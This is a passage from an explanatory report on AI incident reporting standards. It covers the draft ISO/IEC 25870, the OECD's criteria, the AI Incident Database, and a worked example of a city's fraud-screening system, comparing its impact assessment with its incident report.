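ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has already turned the criteria into a record that computers can exchange. *AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has a field for each of the 29 criteria and makes the same seven mandatory, along with a version number, but it does not match the OECD's framework exactly. Its severity list contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", presumably by mistake. It splits public interest and critical infrastructure into two harm types, and its list of tasks omits content generation, which is what many of today's best-known AI systems do. The machine-readable version also contains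 syntax errors, so a program could not read it as printed. These problems are all easy to correct, but until someone does so, two databases that both follow the OECD's framework could classify the same report differently.

### From framework to draft standard

The OECD's framework had broad support before it reached ISO. BSI's proposal for the new standard, *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reports that a group of more than 60 experts began developing the framework in 2023 and that 44 countries approved the result by consensus. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI agreed to the OECD's spring 2025 request. A record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, gives 7 July 2025 as the project's registration date.

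Its title has become narrower since BSI proposed a "common reporting framework". DIN, the German standards institute, lists the project as *Reporting for AI incidents*, assigned to the subcommittee's group on foundational standards. The current title refers only to "data elements", the individual fields of a report.

The scope statement has changed too. The version that ISS records covers reports of incidents "that have occurred", while the version Garris presented in May 2026 omits those words. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that contain AI. An injured patient or a journalist is not an organisation, so the statement does not fit well with the OECD's aim of letting anyone report, though individuals like these could presumably still use the fields.

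By May 2026 the working draft had 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD's framework. The drafters had rearranged them into five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis, and other. Incident information, which describes the harm, is the largest category. Garris does not list the seven additional elements, but says the guiding principle is backward compatibility with the OECD's framework. Compatibility will take some care, because the draft counts near misses as incidents. If the drafters keep the OECD's severity scale, a lethal dose that a nurse catches will be an "AI incident" with the severity "serious hazard".

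The project does not seem to have advanced since. ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still lists it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, and adds that a working group has prepared a draft. The remaining stages are a committee draft, a draft international standard, a final draft and publication. The target date of 19 October 2027 leaves the drafters less than eleven months for these stages, which looks optimistic.

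### Risk-based framing

Garris describes the draft's framing as "risk-based" and derived from ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 and 42005. Garris adds that the framing refers to reporting or monitoring for risk management, so "risk-based" probably means that organisations use incident reports to manage their risks. The phrase could also mean that riskier systems need longer reports, or that only risky systems need reports, but either reading would make little sense in a draft that does not cover when to report.

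Each of the three standards describes part of that work. ISO/IEC 23894 covers how to manage risks specific to AI and build risk management into an organisation's AI activities (ISO, 2024). Of the other two, one covers the management system and the other covers impact assessments. In the hospital, a report of the tenfold dose would give the risk assessors better evidence of how often such errors occur. It might also describe a failure that the impact assessment had missed.

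The OECD wrote its framework mainly for policymakers who want to see which kinds of AI system cause harm, and in which countries and industries. The reports are also for people such as a hospital's risk manager, who wants to know what to change on the ward. The optional criteria, such as steps to reproduce the event, may be more useful to the risk manager than some of the mandatory ones.

The drafters also compared their elements with existing reporting schemes. Garris lists these:

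- in security, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue of known software flaws, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems;
- in medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch reports and its database of problems with devices, and the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests;
- in consumer safety, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's form for reporting unsafe products;
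- in AI law, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

The aim is to complement these schemes by describing the AI system and the harm in more detail. For example, a US hospital that reported an overdose through MedWatch could add the ISO elements that describe how the software contributed. The list includes no schemes from aviation, rail or road transport, where investigators have long experience of establishing causes, but Garris says it covers only the comparisons made so far.

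### What the draft leaves out

The draft does not specify when to report an incident, who is responsible for reporting it or who should receive the report. According to Garris, it also does not cover how to design, develop, deploy or operate a system for reporting and managing incidents, or who should own and operate that system.

Under BSI's proposal, the framework is not a tool for post-market surveillance, evaluation or monitoring, although it may provide useful information for them. A supplier therefore could not meet a duty to monitor its dosing software by waiting for completed forms, since these cover only events that someone noticed and chose to report.

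BSI leaves it to the appropriate authority to investigate whether an AI system caused an incident, and the framework does not aim to prove this. A mandatory question includes "direct cause" among its possible answers, but the response is best read as the reporter's opinion. A database that published it as a finding would be unfair to the supplier.

### The case for a narrow standard

There is good evidence that incident data is hard to combine or compare without a common format. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) compared the only two databases they found that were meant to capture all publicly known AI incidents. The two collected different information about each event and defined harm differently, so researchers could not easily combine them. Dixon and Frase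 found a similar problem in US healthcare, where fragmented reporting schemes had produced data that nobody could compare.

Later reviews suggest that little has changed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) identifies a lack of standard terms, definitions and taxonomies. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists gaps that earlier research found in definitions, reporting formats, assessment procedures and incentives to disclose. ISO/IEC 25870 would help with definitions and reporting formats. It would do little for incentives, since a hospital that fears a lawsuit will not report an overdose even if it has a good form.

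The main argument for standardizing only the form of reports is that countries can agree on a form more easily than on a duty to report. Some laws require reports only of serious harm, while others also cover certain events that only increase a risk. An international standard with its own threshold would conflict with some of these laws, but a list of fields could avoid this. BSI also warns that without a common format, countries will develop separate ones, which would be much harder to align later. A company that sells the same software in twenty countries would then have to describe one fault in several ways.

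The limit on causation is justified because, if anyone can file a report, many reporters will be guessing about the cause. Requiring proof would exclude most patients, but treating their guesses as proof would be worse.

### Dixon and Frase's alternative

Dixon and Frase want a common format too, but as one part of a larger system. They propose combining three kinds of reporting:

- mandatory reporting, in which organisations have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency;
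- voluntary reporting, in which individuals and groups can report incidents outside that duty, usually under clear guidelines;
- citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdogs report what they see.

A central authority would set minimum requirements, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, as investigation boards do in transport.

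The argument for combining different kinds of reporting is that each misses some incidents. Healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which left out many incidents. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards to a series of mandates. Mandatory reporting also has gaps, because a company can report only the incidents it knows about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures, so the figure may not apply to hospitals, but a patient's family could easily notice a bad reaction that no software had flagged.

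How much reporting should be mandatory is harder to settle. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate over whether to require reports only of serious incidents or, as CSET's researchers favor, of every incident and near miss. More reports mean more work for the sender and the receiver. But some harms that look trivial individually are serious in total. If dosing software gave thousands of children slightly too little pain relief, no single case would count as serious.

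A combined system would need a reporting form, and ISO/IEC 25870 could supply it, so the two do not compete. The risk is that governments publish the form without building the rest of the system. They could also build the rest before the form is ready, as the United States may be doing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a new White House task force declared in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and days later put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for them to do so. The task force is deciding when developers report and to whom while the international format is still a working draft. If it also writes its own form, the ISO/IEC drafters will have another scheme to align with.

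### Is the set of fields sufficient?

The draft describes its contents as a "minimally sufficient" set of data elements. Whether they are sufficient depends on what the report is for, and Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on that. A report could be meant to explain what caused an event, identify events that deserve an investigation, or help researchers find patterns across many events. The OECD's criteria seem adequate for finding patterns and for flagging an event, provided the reporter fills in some of the optional ones, but they are too limited for working out a cause.

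In a follow-up paper from January 2025, CSET proposed contents for mandatory reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Most of these resemble the OECD's dimensions, and the technical data differ the most. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET asks for documents such as model cards and datasheets, which describe how developers built and tested a model and what data they used. It also asks how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. A supplier could attach these documents quickly, but a hospital might not have them and a patient would not, so they make more sense in a mandatory report from a company than in a form for everyone. CSET also recommends an investigative agency because some facts will not be clear when the report is due.

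Better reporting fields help only if someone has kept the information needed to fill them in. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an AI agent used, which analysts need to find the cause of an incident. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, and its logs may be the only record of what it did. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that information about an incident cannot be reconstructed only in retrospect. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends specifying which data the leading developers must preserve, independently investigating sufficiently serious events, and checking that developers have fixed what went wrong. To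 require any of this, ISO/IEC 25870 would have to go well beyond a list of fields.

Some improvements would still fit within the draft's narrow scope. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that each report state whether it is initial, follow-up or final, and that a reference number link reports on the same incident. They also recommend that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The hospital could then report a suspected cause as an estimate on the day of an overdose and correct it a month later. The OECD's 29 criteria don't include any of these details.

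None of the 29 OECD criteria covers whether the organisation had carried out an impact assessment or whether the assessment had foreseen the harm. The seven elements that the drafters have added may include a question about this, which would suit a standard that takes its framing from ISO/IEC 42005. Answers of yes, no or unknown would be enough at first. Over many reports, they would give some idea of how often assessments miss the harms that later occur.

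## One system in both records: a worked comparison

Filling in both records for the same system is the easiest way to see how much they share. In this invented case, a city uses an AI system to screen 20,000 benefit claims a year for fraud, and 5,000 of them come from people who are not native speakers of the local language. The system holds payment on suspicious claims until a caseworker checks them. In its impact assessment, the city forecast that the system would wrongly hold 4% of honest claims, whatever the claimant's first language.

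The supplier then updates the model, and for the next quarter the system wrongly holds 12% of honest claims from non-native speakers. Assuming for simplicity that every claim is honest, the system wrongly holds about 150 of the 1,250 claims that non-native speakers make in the quarter, instead of 50.

### The assessment before the update

The table follows the headings of the ISO/IEC 42005 template, as Standards Australia lists them, except for the last two rows, which the city added.

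| Heading | The city's entry |
| --- | --- |
| General information and description | Claim-screening system, version 1, licensed from a supplier for a yearly fee |
| Functionalities and purpose | Scores claims for signs of fraud and holds suspicious ones, to prevent fraudulent payments |
| Intended and unintended uses | Choosing claims for a caseworker to check; not deciding whether someone committed fraud |
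| Data | Five years of the city's claims, a quarter of them from non-native speakers |
| Algorithms and models | The supplier's model, which the supplier updates |
| Deployment environment | One city, with claim forms in the local language only |
| Interested parties | Claimants, including non-native speakers, and their children; caseworkers; advice charities |
| Benefits and harms | Less fraud; late payment of about 800 honest claims a year, 200 of them from non-native speakers (moderate harm, almost certain to occur) |
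| System failure | The model treats unusual wording as a sign of fraud |
| Foreseeable misuse | Caseworkers treat a hold as proof of fraud |
| Measures | A caseworker checks every held claim within four weeks, with enough staff for 200 checks a quarter |
| Approval | Signed by the director of benefits |

Under ISO's final draft, the city should have considered revising this assessment before installing the update. It did not, perhaps because the supplier delivered the update as routine maintenance.

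### The incident report after it

At the end of the quarter, the city sees the 12% in its figures and decides to file a report using the OECD's framework. The next table lists all 29 criteria from Perset and colleagues with the city's answers, grouped by how much the assessment helps. "Answered" means the city can copy the answer from the assessment. "Partly" means the assessment supplies some of the answer or narrows it down, and "new" means the city has to get the answer from the event. Asterisks mark the mandatory criteria.

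| Criterion | The city's answer | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6. Country | The city's own country | Answered |
| 9. Organisations | The supplier and the city | Answered |
| 14. Affected stakeholders | General public; children; other (non-native speakers) | Answered |
| 17. Industry | Public administration | Answered |
| 18. Business function | Citizen service | Answered |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Narrow (one city) | Answered |
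| 23. Usage rights | Fee-based | Answered |
| 25. Task | Event and anomaly detection | Answered |
| 26. Autonomy | Medium: the system holds claims before a caseworker sees them | Answered |
| 3. How the system is related to the incident* | Direct cause; human error (infrequent monitoring) | Partly |
| 8. Name and version | Same name, but version 2 | Partly |
| 11. Harm type* | Economic; human or fundamental rights | Partly |
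| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | Partly |
| 15. Impact on rights | Possible discrimination against non-native speakers | Partly |
| 16. AI principles | Fairness; robustness | Partly |
| 19. Critical functions | Government operations and public administration | Partly |
| 21. Link to training data | Suspected; the supplier used new data for the update | Partly |
| 22. Link to the model | Yes; the rate rose after the update | Partly |
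| 24. Several AI systems | None known, though some claimants may have used translation software | Partly |
| 1. Title* | Benefit system wrongly holds non-native speakers' claims | New |
| 2. Description* | An account of the quarter | New |
| 4. Submitter* | A benefits manager, with an email address | New |
| 5. Date of first known occurrence | The day of the update | New |
| 7. Supporting material* | Hold rates by first language | New |
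| 10. Severity* | Incident | New |
| 12. Amount of harm | 150 non-native speakers with late payments, 100 more than forecast | New |
| 27. Action taken | Went back to version 1; brought in extra caseworkers | New |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Run both versions on the quarter's claims | New |
| 29. Additional information | 100 held claims still waiting for a check | New |

The assessment contains full answers to nine criteria and partial answers to ten, and the answers to the other ten are new. Some of these classifications are debatable. Usage rights count as answered only because the city happened to mention the licence fee, and the link to critical functions could arguably count as fully answered. Most of the ten new answers are harder to reclassify because they did not exist until something went wrong.

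Of the seven mandatory criteria, the assessment covers two in part and none in full, and the other five require new information. It therefore saves the city little work on the shortest report the framework allows. It helps more with the optional criteria, which a busy office would be tempted to skip.

If the city copied the name and version from the assessment, it would wrongly report version 1, which had worked as forecast. The OECD's options for affected stakeholders include children and workers but no group defined by language, so the city has to choose "other" and type in "non-native speakers". Another city might type "migrants" for the same people.

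### What only the assessment contains

Several entries in the assessment have no equivalent among the 29 criteria:

- the expected benefits, such as less fraud;
- the harms that the city foresaw but that have not occurred;
- how likely the city thought each harm was;
- the safeguards it planned, as opposed to the action it took afterwards;
- who approved the system, and on what forecast.

An authority that received only the report would not know that the director had approved a system expected to delay 800 honest claims a year. Sidhu and colleagues argue that records of safeguards, approval pathways and risk assumptions can help investigators determine whether governance choices or procedural gaps contributed to an incident. The city could provide these records by attaching the assessment as supporting material.

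The assessment, in turn, contains little about what to do after an event. NIST compared a draft of ISO/IEC 42005 with its own AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, and found no clause that matched the part on response, recovery and communication plans. The comparison slightly understates what the standard covers because it omits the clause on measures against harm. NIST also found no match for the parts on third-party software and suppliers. This second gap is a bigger problem for this city because a supplier's update caused the incident.

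### What the city can do with the overlap

The city can recognise 12% as abnormal because it had forecast 4%. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a harm is continuous and widespread, the useful trigger is an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, because its mere presence would trigger alerts constantly. Financial firms already take a similar approach to fraud, monitoring losses against a baseline and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. According to the paper, no AI framework has yet adopted this principle.

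| Claimants | Claims in the quarter | Forecast holds | Actual holds | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 3,750 | 150 | 150 | 4% |
| Non-native speakers | 1,250 | 50 | 150 | 12% |
| All | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 6% |

With monthly checks, the city could have noticed much sooner. Non-native speakers make about 417 claims a month. The system should hold about 17 of them, but after the update it holds about 50. An alert set for more than 30 would have gone off by chance in only about one month in a thousand, but the faulty update would almost certainly have triggered it in the first month. The overall hold rate also rose, from 4% to 6%, but the city could not have learned from that figure who was affected.

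In practice, some of the held claims would be fraudulent, and the city would learn which ones only after a caseworker checked them. It would have to monitor all holds instead of only the wrongful ones, so a rise could mean more fraud rather than more wrongful holds. It would also have to record each claimant's first language, which some claimants may not want to give to a system that looks for fraud.

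A more serious objection is that a baseline can make harm look normal. If the city had forecast 12% for non-native speakers from the start, the system could have delayed the same 150 payments without triggering an alert. A pessimistic forecast protects the city from awkward alerts. The best time to challenge the forecast is at approval, when the director should have to explain why the expected number of wrongful holds is acceptable.

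The city can also use the assessment to work out who else may have been affected. The system's logs identify the 150 non-native speakers whose claims it held, but not their children or the advice charities that dealt with the complaints. The city listed both as interested parties in the assessment, so it can contact the charities and ask families whether they missed a rent payment. It should also look beyond that list to native speakers who have trouble writing. If the model reacts to unusual wording, they may be affected too, even though the average rate for native speakers did not change.

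Finally, the city can use the incident to test its forecast, which was right for native speakers and wrong for non-native speakers. The city cannot tell from this alone whether its original estimate was bad or the update made the system worse. If the rate for non-native speakers was 4% in earlier quarters, the update is the likely cause. The city can check by running both versions on the same claims, which would also show which of the 150 claims version 1 would have held anyway.

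### Different scales

In the assessment, the city rated a wrongful hold as moderate in magnitude and almost certain to occur. In the report, it has to choose from the OECD's severity levels, and neither framework has a method for converting one rating into the other. Likelihood no longer matters, because the harm has happened. The city also based its earlier rating on one late payment, but it is now rating 150 of them together.

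The city chose "incident", but "serious incident" would also be defensible. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and they worded the definition to allow for this, but they do not say how many it takes.

Gomez and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their rules for escalating incidents on ten cases. Regulators clearly treated two of the cases, mass-produced sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, as severe. But on a scale with quantified descriptions, neither reached the second-highest level in any category of harm. Both scored in the middle of the scale in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine these scores. The city's incident similarly involves moderate economic harm and moderate harm to rights.

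Numerical thresholds would help, but the city would still have to decide whom to count. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer incidents at financial firms, where one threshold is an impact on more than 10% of users. These rules do not apply to a benefits office, but if the city borrowed the threshold, the incident would fall below it as a share of all claims (6%) and above it as a share of claims from non-native speakers (12%). The city could settle this in advance by stating in its assessment how many wrongful holds, in which group, would make an incident serious.

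### A system and an event

An assessment covers a system for as long as the city uses it, while a report covers an event. In this case, the event could be the update, the whole quarter or each of the 150 holds. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, or how to count harm spread across many people or deployments.

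One report for the quarter seems most sensible, since all the extra holds probably have the same cause. But the OECD's criteria have a field for the date of the first known occurrence and none for the end date, so an authority could not tell from the structured answers whether the system had delayed payments for a day or for three months.

The 50 holds that the city had expected are harder to deal with. Each one delays an honest person's payment, and the OECD's definition of an incident has no exception for harms that an organisation foresaw and accepted. On a literal reading of that definition, the system was causing incidents every week before the update. Gomez and colleagues call such continuing harms "standing conditions" and argue that reporting rules built around separate events fit them badly. The city gave the figure as 150 late payments, 100 of them above forecast, which at least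 does not hide the harm it had already accepted.

The supplier may also have sold the same update to ten other cities. Each city would then have its own assessment and might file its own report, and none of the reports would show the full scale of the problem. Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents that share a cause and judging their severity together. An authority would need to know the system's name and version to do that here, but both are optional.

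### A harm with no entry

The incident also caused a harm that the city had not listed. The city had enough caseworkers to check 200 claims a quarter, but the system held 300, so 100 were still waiting when the quarter ended. At the normal rate of about 15 checks a week, someone whose claim was held in the last week would wait about six and a half weeks longer than usual. Half of the people with held claims were native speakers, who also waited longer even though their hold rate had not changed.

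The city can describe the backlog in free text in the report, but the assessment has no entry to compare it with. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the city never thought of a backlog or considered it too unlikely to include. Sidhu and colleagues identify the mismatch between categories of future risk and records of actual incidents as another unsolved problem. The city could partly remedy this by listing the harms it had considered and rejected, with a reason for each.

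### Revising the assessment

After the incident, the city should go back to the assessment and change the entries that turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

| Entry | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Description | State which version of the system the assessment covers |
| Data and model | Add what the supplier changed, and its test results by first language |
| Interested parties | Add everyone waiting for a check, and native speakers who have trouble writing |
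| Benefits and harms | Give a separate forecast for each language group; add delays from a backlog |
| System failure | Record the 12% rate, and whether tests confirm that wording was the cause |
| Measures | Test each update on past claims before installing it; check hold rates monthly; plan for extra caseworkers |
| Approval | Get a new signature based on the revised forecasts |

The city should keep 4% as the forecast for version 1, because it has gone back to that version and the forecast may still be right. It should record 12% as the result for version 2, not as a replacement for the forecast. The overall rate of 6% would be a worse replacement, because it describes neither group. If the supplier offers a corrected version 3, the city will need a new forecast and should not assume that the two groups will have the same rate.

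The template has no separate heading for incidents, but the city can record the late payments as actual harms under "benefits and harms". The city should also keep the old assessment with its date, because an investigator would need to know what the city believed when it installed the update.

Some entries, including the system's purpose and intended use, can stay as they are. The city could also reassess only the model, which would be quicker, but according to a note in ISO's draft, a change to a component can alter the effects of the whole system. Here, reassessing only the model would probably have missed the backlog, because it arose from the number of caseworkers.

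## The AI Incident Database: past incidents as evidence for new assessments

The city with the fraud-screening system could have learned from a real case before it wrote its assessment. Dutch authorities falsely accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The case is Incident 101 in the public AI Incident Database (AIID), which is meant partly to help product developers look up how earlier systems went wrong and avoid repeating their mistakes.

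### How a report becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. A "report" is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. Editors attach each report to an "incident", a short entry that they write themselves and that can draw on many reports. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk by the director of the organisation that runs it (McGregor, 2026).

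Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five questions for deciding whether something is an incident:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help cause the harm, so that things would probably have gone differently without it?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
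- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

If a new report covers an event already in the database, the editor adds it to the existing entry. If the report describes a danger but no event, the editor files it as an "issue", which is close to the OECD's "hazard". For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and records the date, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly", because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether they are true.

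An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, so a built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't qualify. The guide allows an "AI system" to include human operators and workflows. If a hospital planned for nurses to check every dose, a nurse who catches an overdose is arguably part of the system, and the event might not qualify, though it would if a visiting relative caught the overdose. The draft ISO/IEC standard would probably count both events.

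### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on language models for this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI, and the monitor handles them as follows:

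1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models classify each article separately. If they label two of an event's three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
3. Another model reads three articles from prominent outlets and writes the title, the summary and details such as harm type and severity.
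4. The same model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

The OECD puts the number of incidents and hazards found each day at around 10 in one passage and 30 in another, perhaps because it updated only one passage.

This method covers far more news than a few editors could read, but it deals poorly with stories that develop slowly. The monitor collects articles for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. The models write the summary only once, when the event enters the monitor. If an inquiry cleared the AI system a year later, the original entry might therefore stay unchanged while news of the inquiry created a second one. AIID editors would add the inquiry's findings to the existing entry. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit events directly, using its 29-criteria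 framework.

### Two taxonomies and one entry

The basic entry gives little detail about the type of harm or its cause, so researchers have added taxonomies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main ones.

The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The taxonomy also separates harm events from near misses and issues, and records the sector, place, date and parties. Two annotators classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*.

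The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy deals with causes. Annotators record what the system was for, what technique it used and what technical failure led to the harm. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential", and record the supporting passage and their reasoning.

The table applies both to Incident 101, using facts from Paeth and colleagues. It is an illustration and not the annotators' own classification.

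| Taxonomy | Item | Incident 101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | Kind of event | Harm event |
| CSET | Tangible harm | Severe financial losses |
| CSET | Intangible harm | Discrimination |
| CSET | Place and date | The Netherlands; start and end unclear |
| GMF | Goal | Detecting fraud (known) |
| GMF | Method | Some form of classification or risk scoring (potential) |
| GMF | Technical failure | Bias in the data or in the factors the algorithm used (potential) |

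Many children went into foster care after the accusations. This was one of the worst consequences, but it is hard to classify because, although observable, it isn't clearly an injury, a loss or damage in the taxonomy's sense.

The entry would still have been useful to the city, which had listed late payments as its main harm and rated them as moderate. The Dutch case suggests that a false suspicion of fraud can lead to much worse harm, especially if caseworkers treat it as proof. The GMF rows suggest comparing error rates between groups as a test before installing the system. The city could find the entry without knowing about the Dutch scandal, because the AIID's "Risk Checklists" let users search for incidents by goal, method or failure.

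By 2024, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents and the GMF taxonomy to 188, so a search that relies on either taxonomy will miss most of the database.

### Where classification is hard

Paeth and colleagues, who include the database's editors, reviewed its incidents and both taxonomies for cases that were hard to handle with their methods. They grouped the difficulties into four themes but did not count how many incidents each theme affects.

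The first problem is deciding when an incident begins and ends, which affects what counts as one incident. Nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory algorithm entered the Dutch process, and the harm to families had no clear end. The editors made one entry, but could have treated each family as a separate incident. Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. Under the 2026 guide, a campaign and a notable event within it can have separate entries, even if both rest on the same report. This makes both easier to find, but someone who adds up the entries may count the same harm twice.

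Many incidents are nearly identical. The same car model can crash repeatedly for similar reasons, and a chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times. The database's editors call a new event a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. They often can't tell whether a car crash is a variant, because reports may give no technical details that distinguish it from other crashes.

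Some harms to society may not be visible in any one person's life. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the election. It isn't clear that any individual user was harmed. The editors include such cases but find them among the hardest to compare with other incidents.

The last difficulty is that some facts are uncertain. Some exist but are not public, such as how a company configured its system. Others are unknowable, because the logs are gone or because nobody can tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Compulsory reporting would help with only the first kind. The GMF labels do separate what is known from what is likely, but they are less useful for a deepfake that works as its maker intended, since there may be no technical failure to record.

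Annotators disagree even when they have the same facts. The CSET team found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation but did not remove it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small pilot that measured this disagreement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 AIID incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement on the risk level under the EU AI Act was 0.56.

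The pilot also tested eight language models against the labels that the reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several matched or beat the human figure on severity, but four did worse than chance on the EU risk level. With clearer instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human figure on all five taxonomies in the study. This is encouraging, but the human figure is not a high bar. It compares two reviewers' labels from before their discussion, while the models were scored against the agreed labels, which are probably a steadier target. The team also improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents as the test, and it plans a larger study.

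### Carnegie Mellon's comparison with other fields

Better source documents would solve some of these problems. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, compares the documentation of AI incidents with practice in aviation and cybersecurity, and with government registers of AI systems. The comparison is qualitative and uses no statistics or sample of incidents.

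Turri finds three reasons why AI incidents are hard to document. Failures depend on where and how an organisation uses a system. They can arise at many points, including data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident. A system's visible behaviour often does not reveal the cause of a failure. Aviation and cybersecurity have reporting channels that produce first-hand accounts, whereas AI databases rely mostly on accounts from outsiders. An earlier poster by Turri and Dzombak describes a confidential aviation reporting system with over a million reports from pilots, mechanics and others.

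Turri makes three proposals:

- a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials can validate and investigate;
- an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers;
- a database of AI systems that exists before anything goes wrong, with links to later incident reports.

The third would do the most to connect incidents with assessments. Canada already compiles its register of government AI systems partly from published impact assessments, so linking a register entry to an incident would also link the incident to the assessment's forecast. The first may be the hardest to achieve. McGregor points out that the data companies need to make products safer can also expose them to liability, which makes collecting it politically difficult.

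### Do past incidents improve assessments?

The closest test is *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that drafts risk reports for AI models. It started from model cards, in which developers describe their models. Of about 461,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, only 14% had sections related to risk, and 96% of those were copies of other cards. *RiskRAG* kept 2,672 distinct cards and added 649 incidents from the AIID.

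Given a description of a model, RiskRAG finds the model cards and incidents that resemble it most. A language model rewrites them as a list of risks, links each risk to likely uses and suggests ways to reduce it. Risks that affect many uses, or that have already caused real harm, go at the top of the list. Rao and colleagues included incidents partly because they reveal harms from how people use AI, which model cards tend to leave out.

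Sixteen developers helped to design the report, and two studies then compared it with ordinary model cards. In the first study, 50 developers had to write to a manager asking for approval to use a model in hiring. Each did the task with both kinds of report, for different models, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. They rated it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, against 3.40 for the model card, and 4.08 against 3.08 for clear ways to reduce risks. Its lead on relevance to the task was small (4.27 against 4.04) and not statistically significant, which is a little disappointing because an impact assessment is about a particular use.

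The second study had 115 participants: 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for a media task, read a risk report, and could then change their choice. After reading RiskRAG's report, developers identified more risks, proposed more mitigations and explained their choices better than after reading a model card. Designers identified more risks and gave better explanations. The media professionals' improvement was not statistically significant, although 70% of them preferred RiskRAG, a larger share than in either other group.

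Developers and designers both changed their choice of model slightly more often with RiskRAG (82% against 76% for developers, 70% against 62% for designers). Confidence fell after people read either kind of report. It fell more with RiskRAG, which Rao and colleagues link to more careful thinking, but the difference between the two reports was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues also chose models that were about equally good, so the study could not show whether anyone made a better decision.

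More importantly, neither study isolates the effect of the incidents. RiskRAG's report also differed from the model cards in layout, and it included a ranking and more advice. In the second study, everyone read about a relevant incident before making their final choice, whichever report they got. One incident involved software that had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", and the other involved a transcription tool that had invented violent language.

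*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a template developed over five versions with the help of 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Eight practitioners and five experts then compared a completed report, on an AI assistant for meetings, with one based on the usual structure of existing assessments. They found the new report more complete and broader in the impacts it covered, and thought both were highly adaptable to other uses. The designers had started from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and existing templates, not from incident records. The results therefore suggest that a better template helps, but the study did not test whether using past incidents does.

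In a fair test, every assessor would get the same system and the same form, but only half would get entries from the AIID. Researchers could then compare the harms each group listed with the harms that later occurred. Until someone does this, the case for using incidents in assessments rests mostly on common sense. That case is still fairly strong, because city officials who read about the Dutch families are unlikely to overlook discrimination.

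### Missing incidents and missing details

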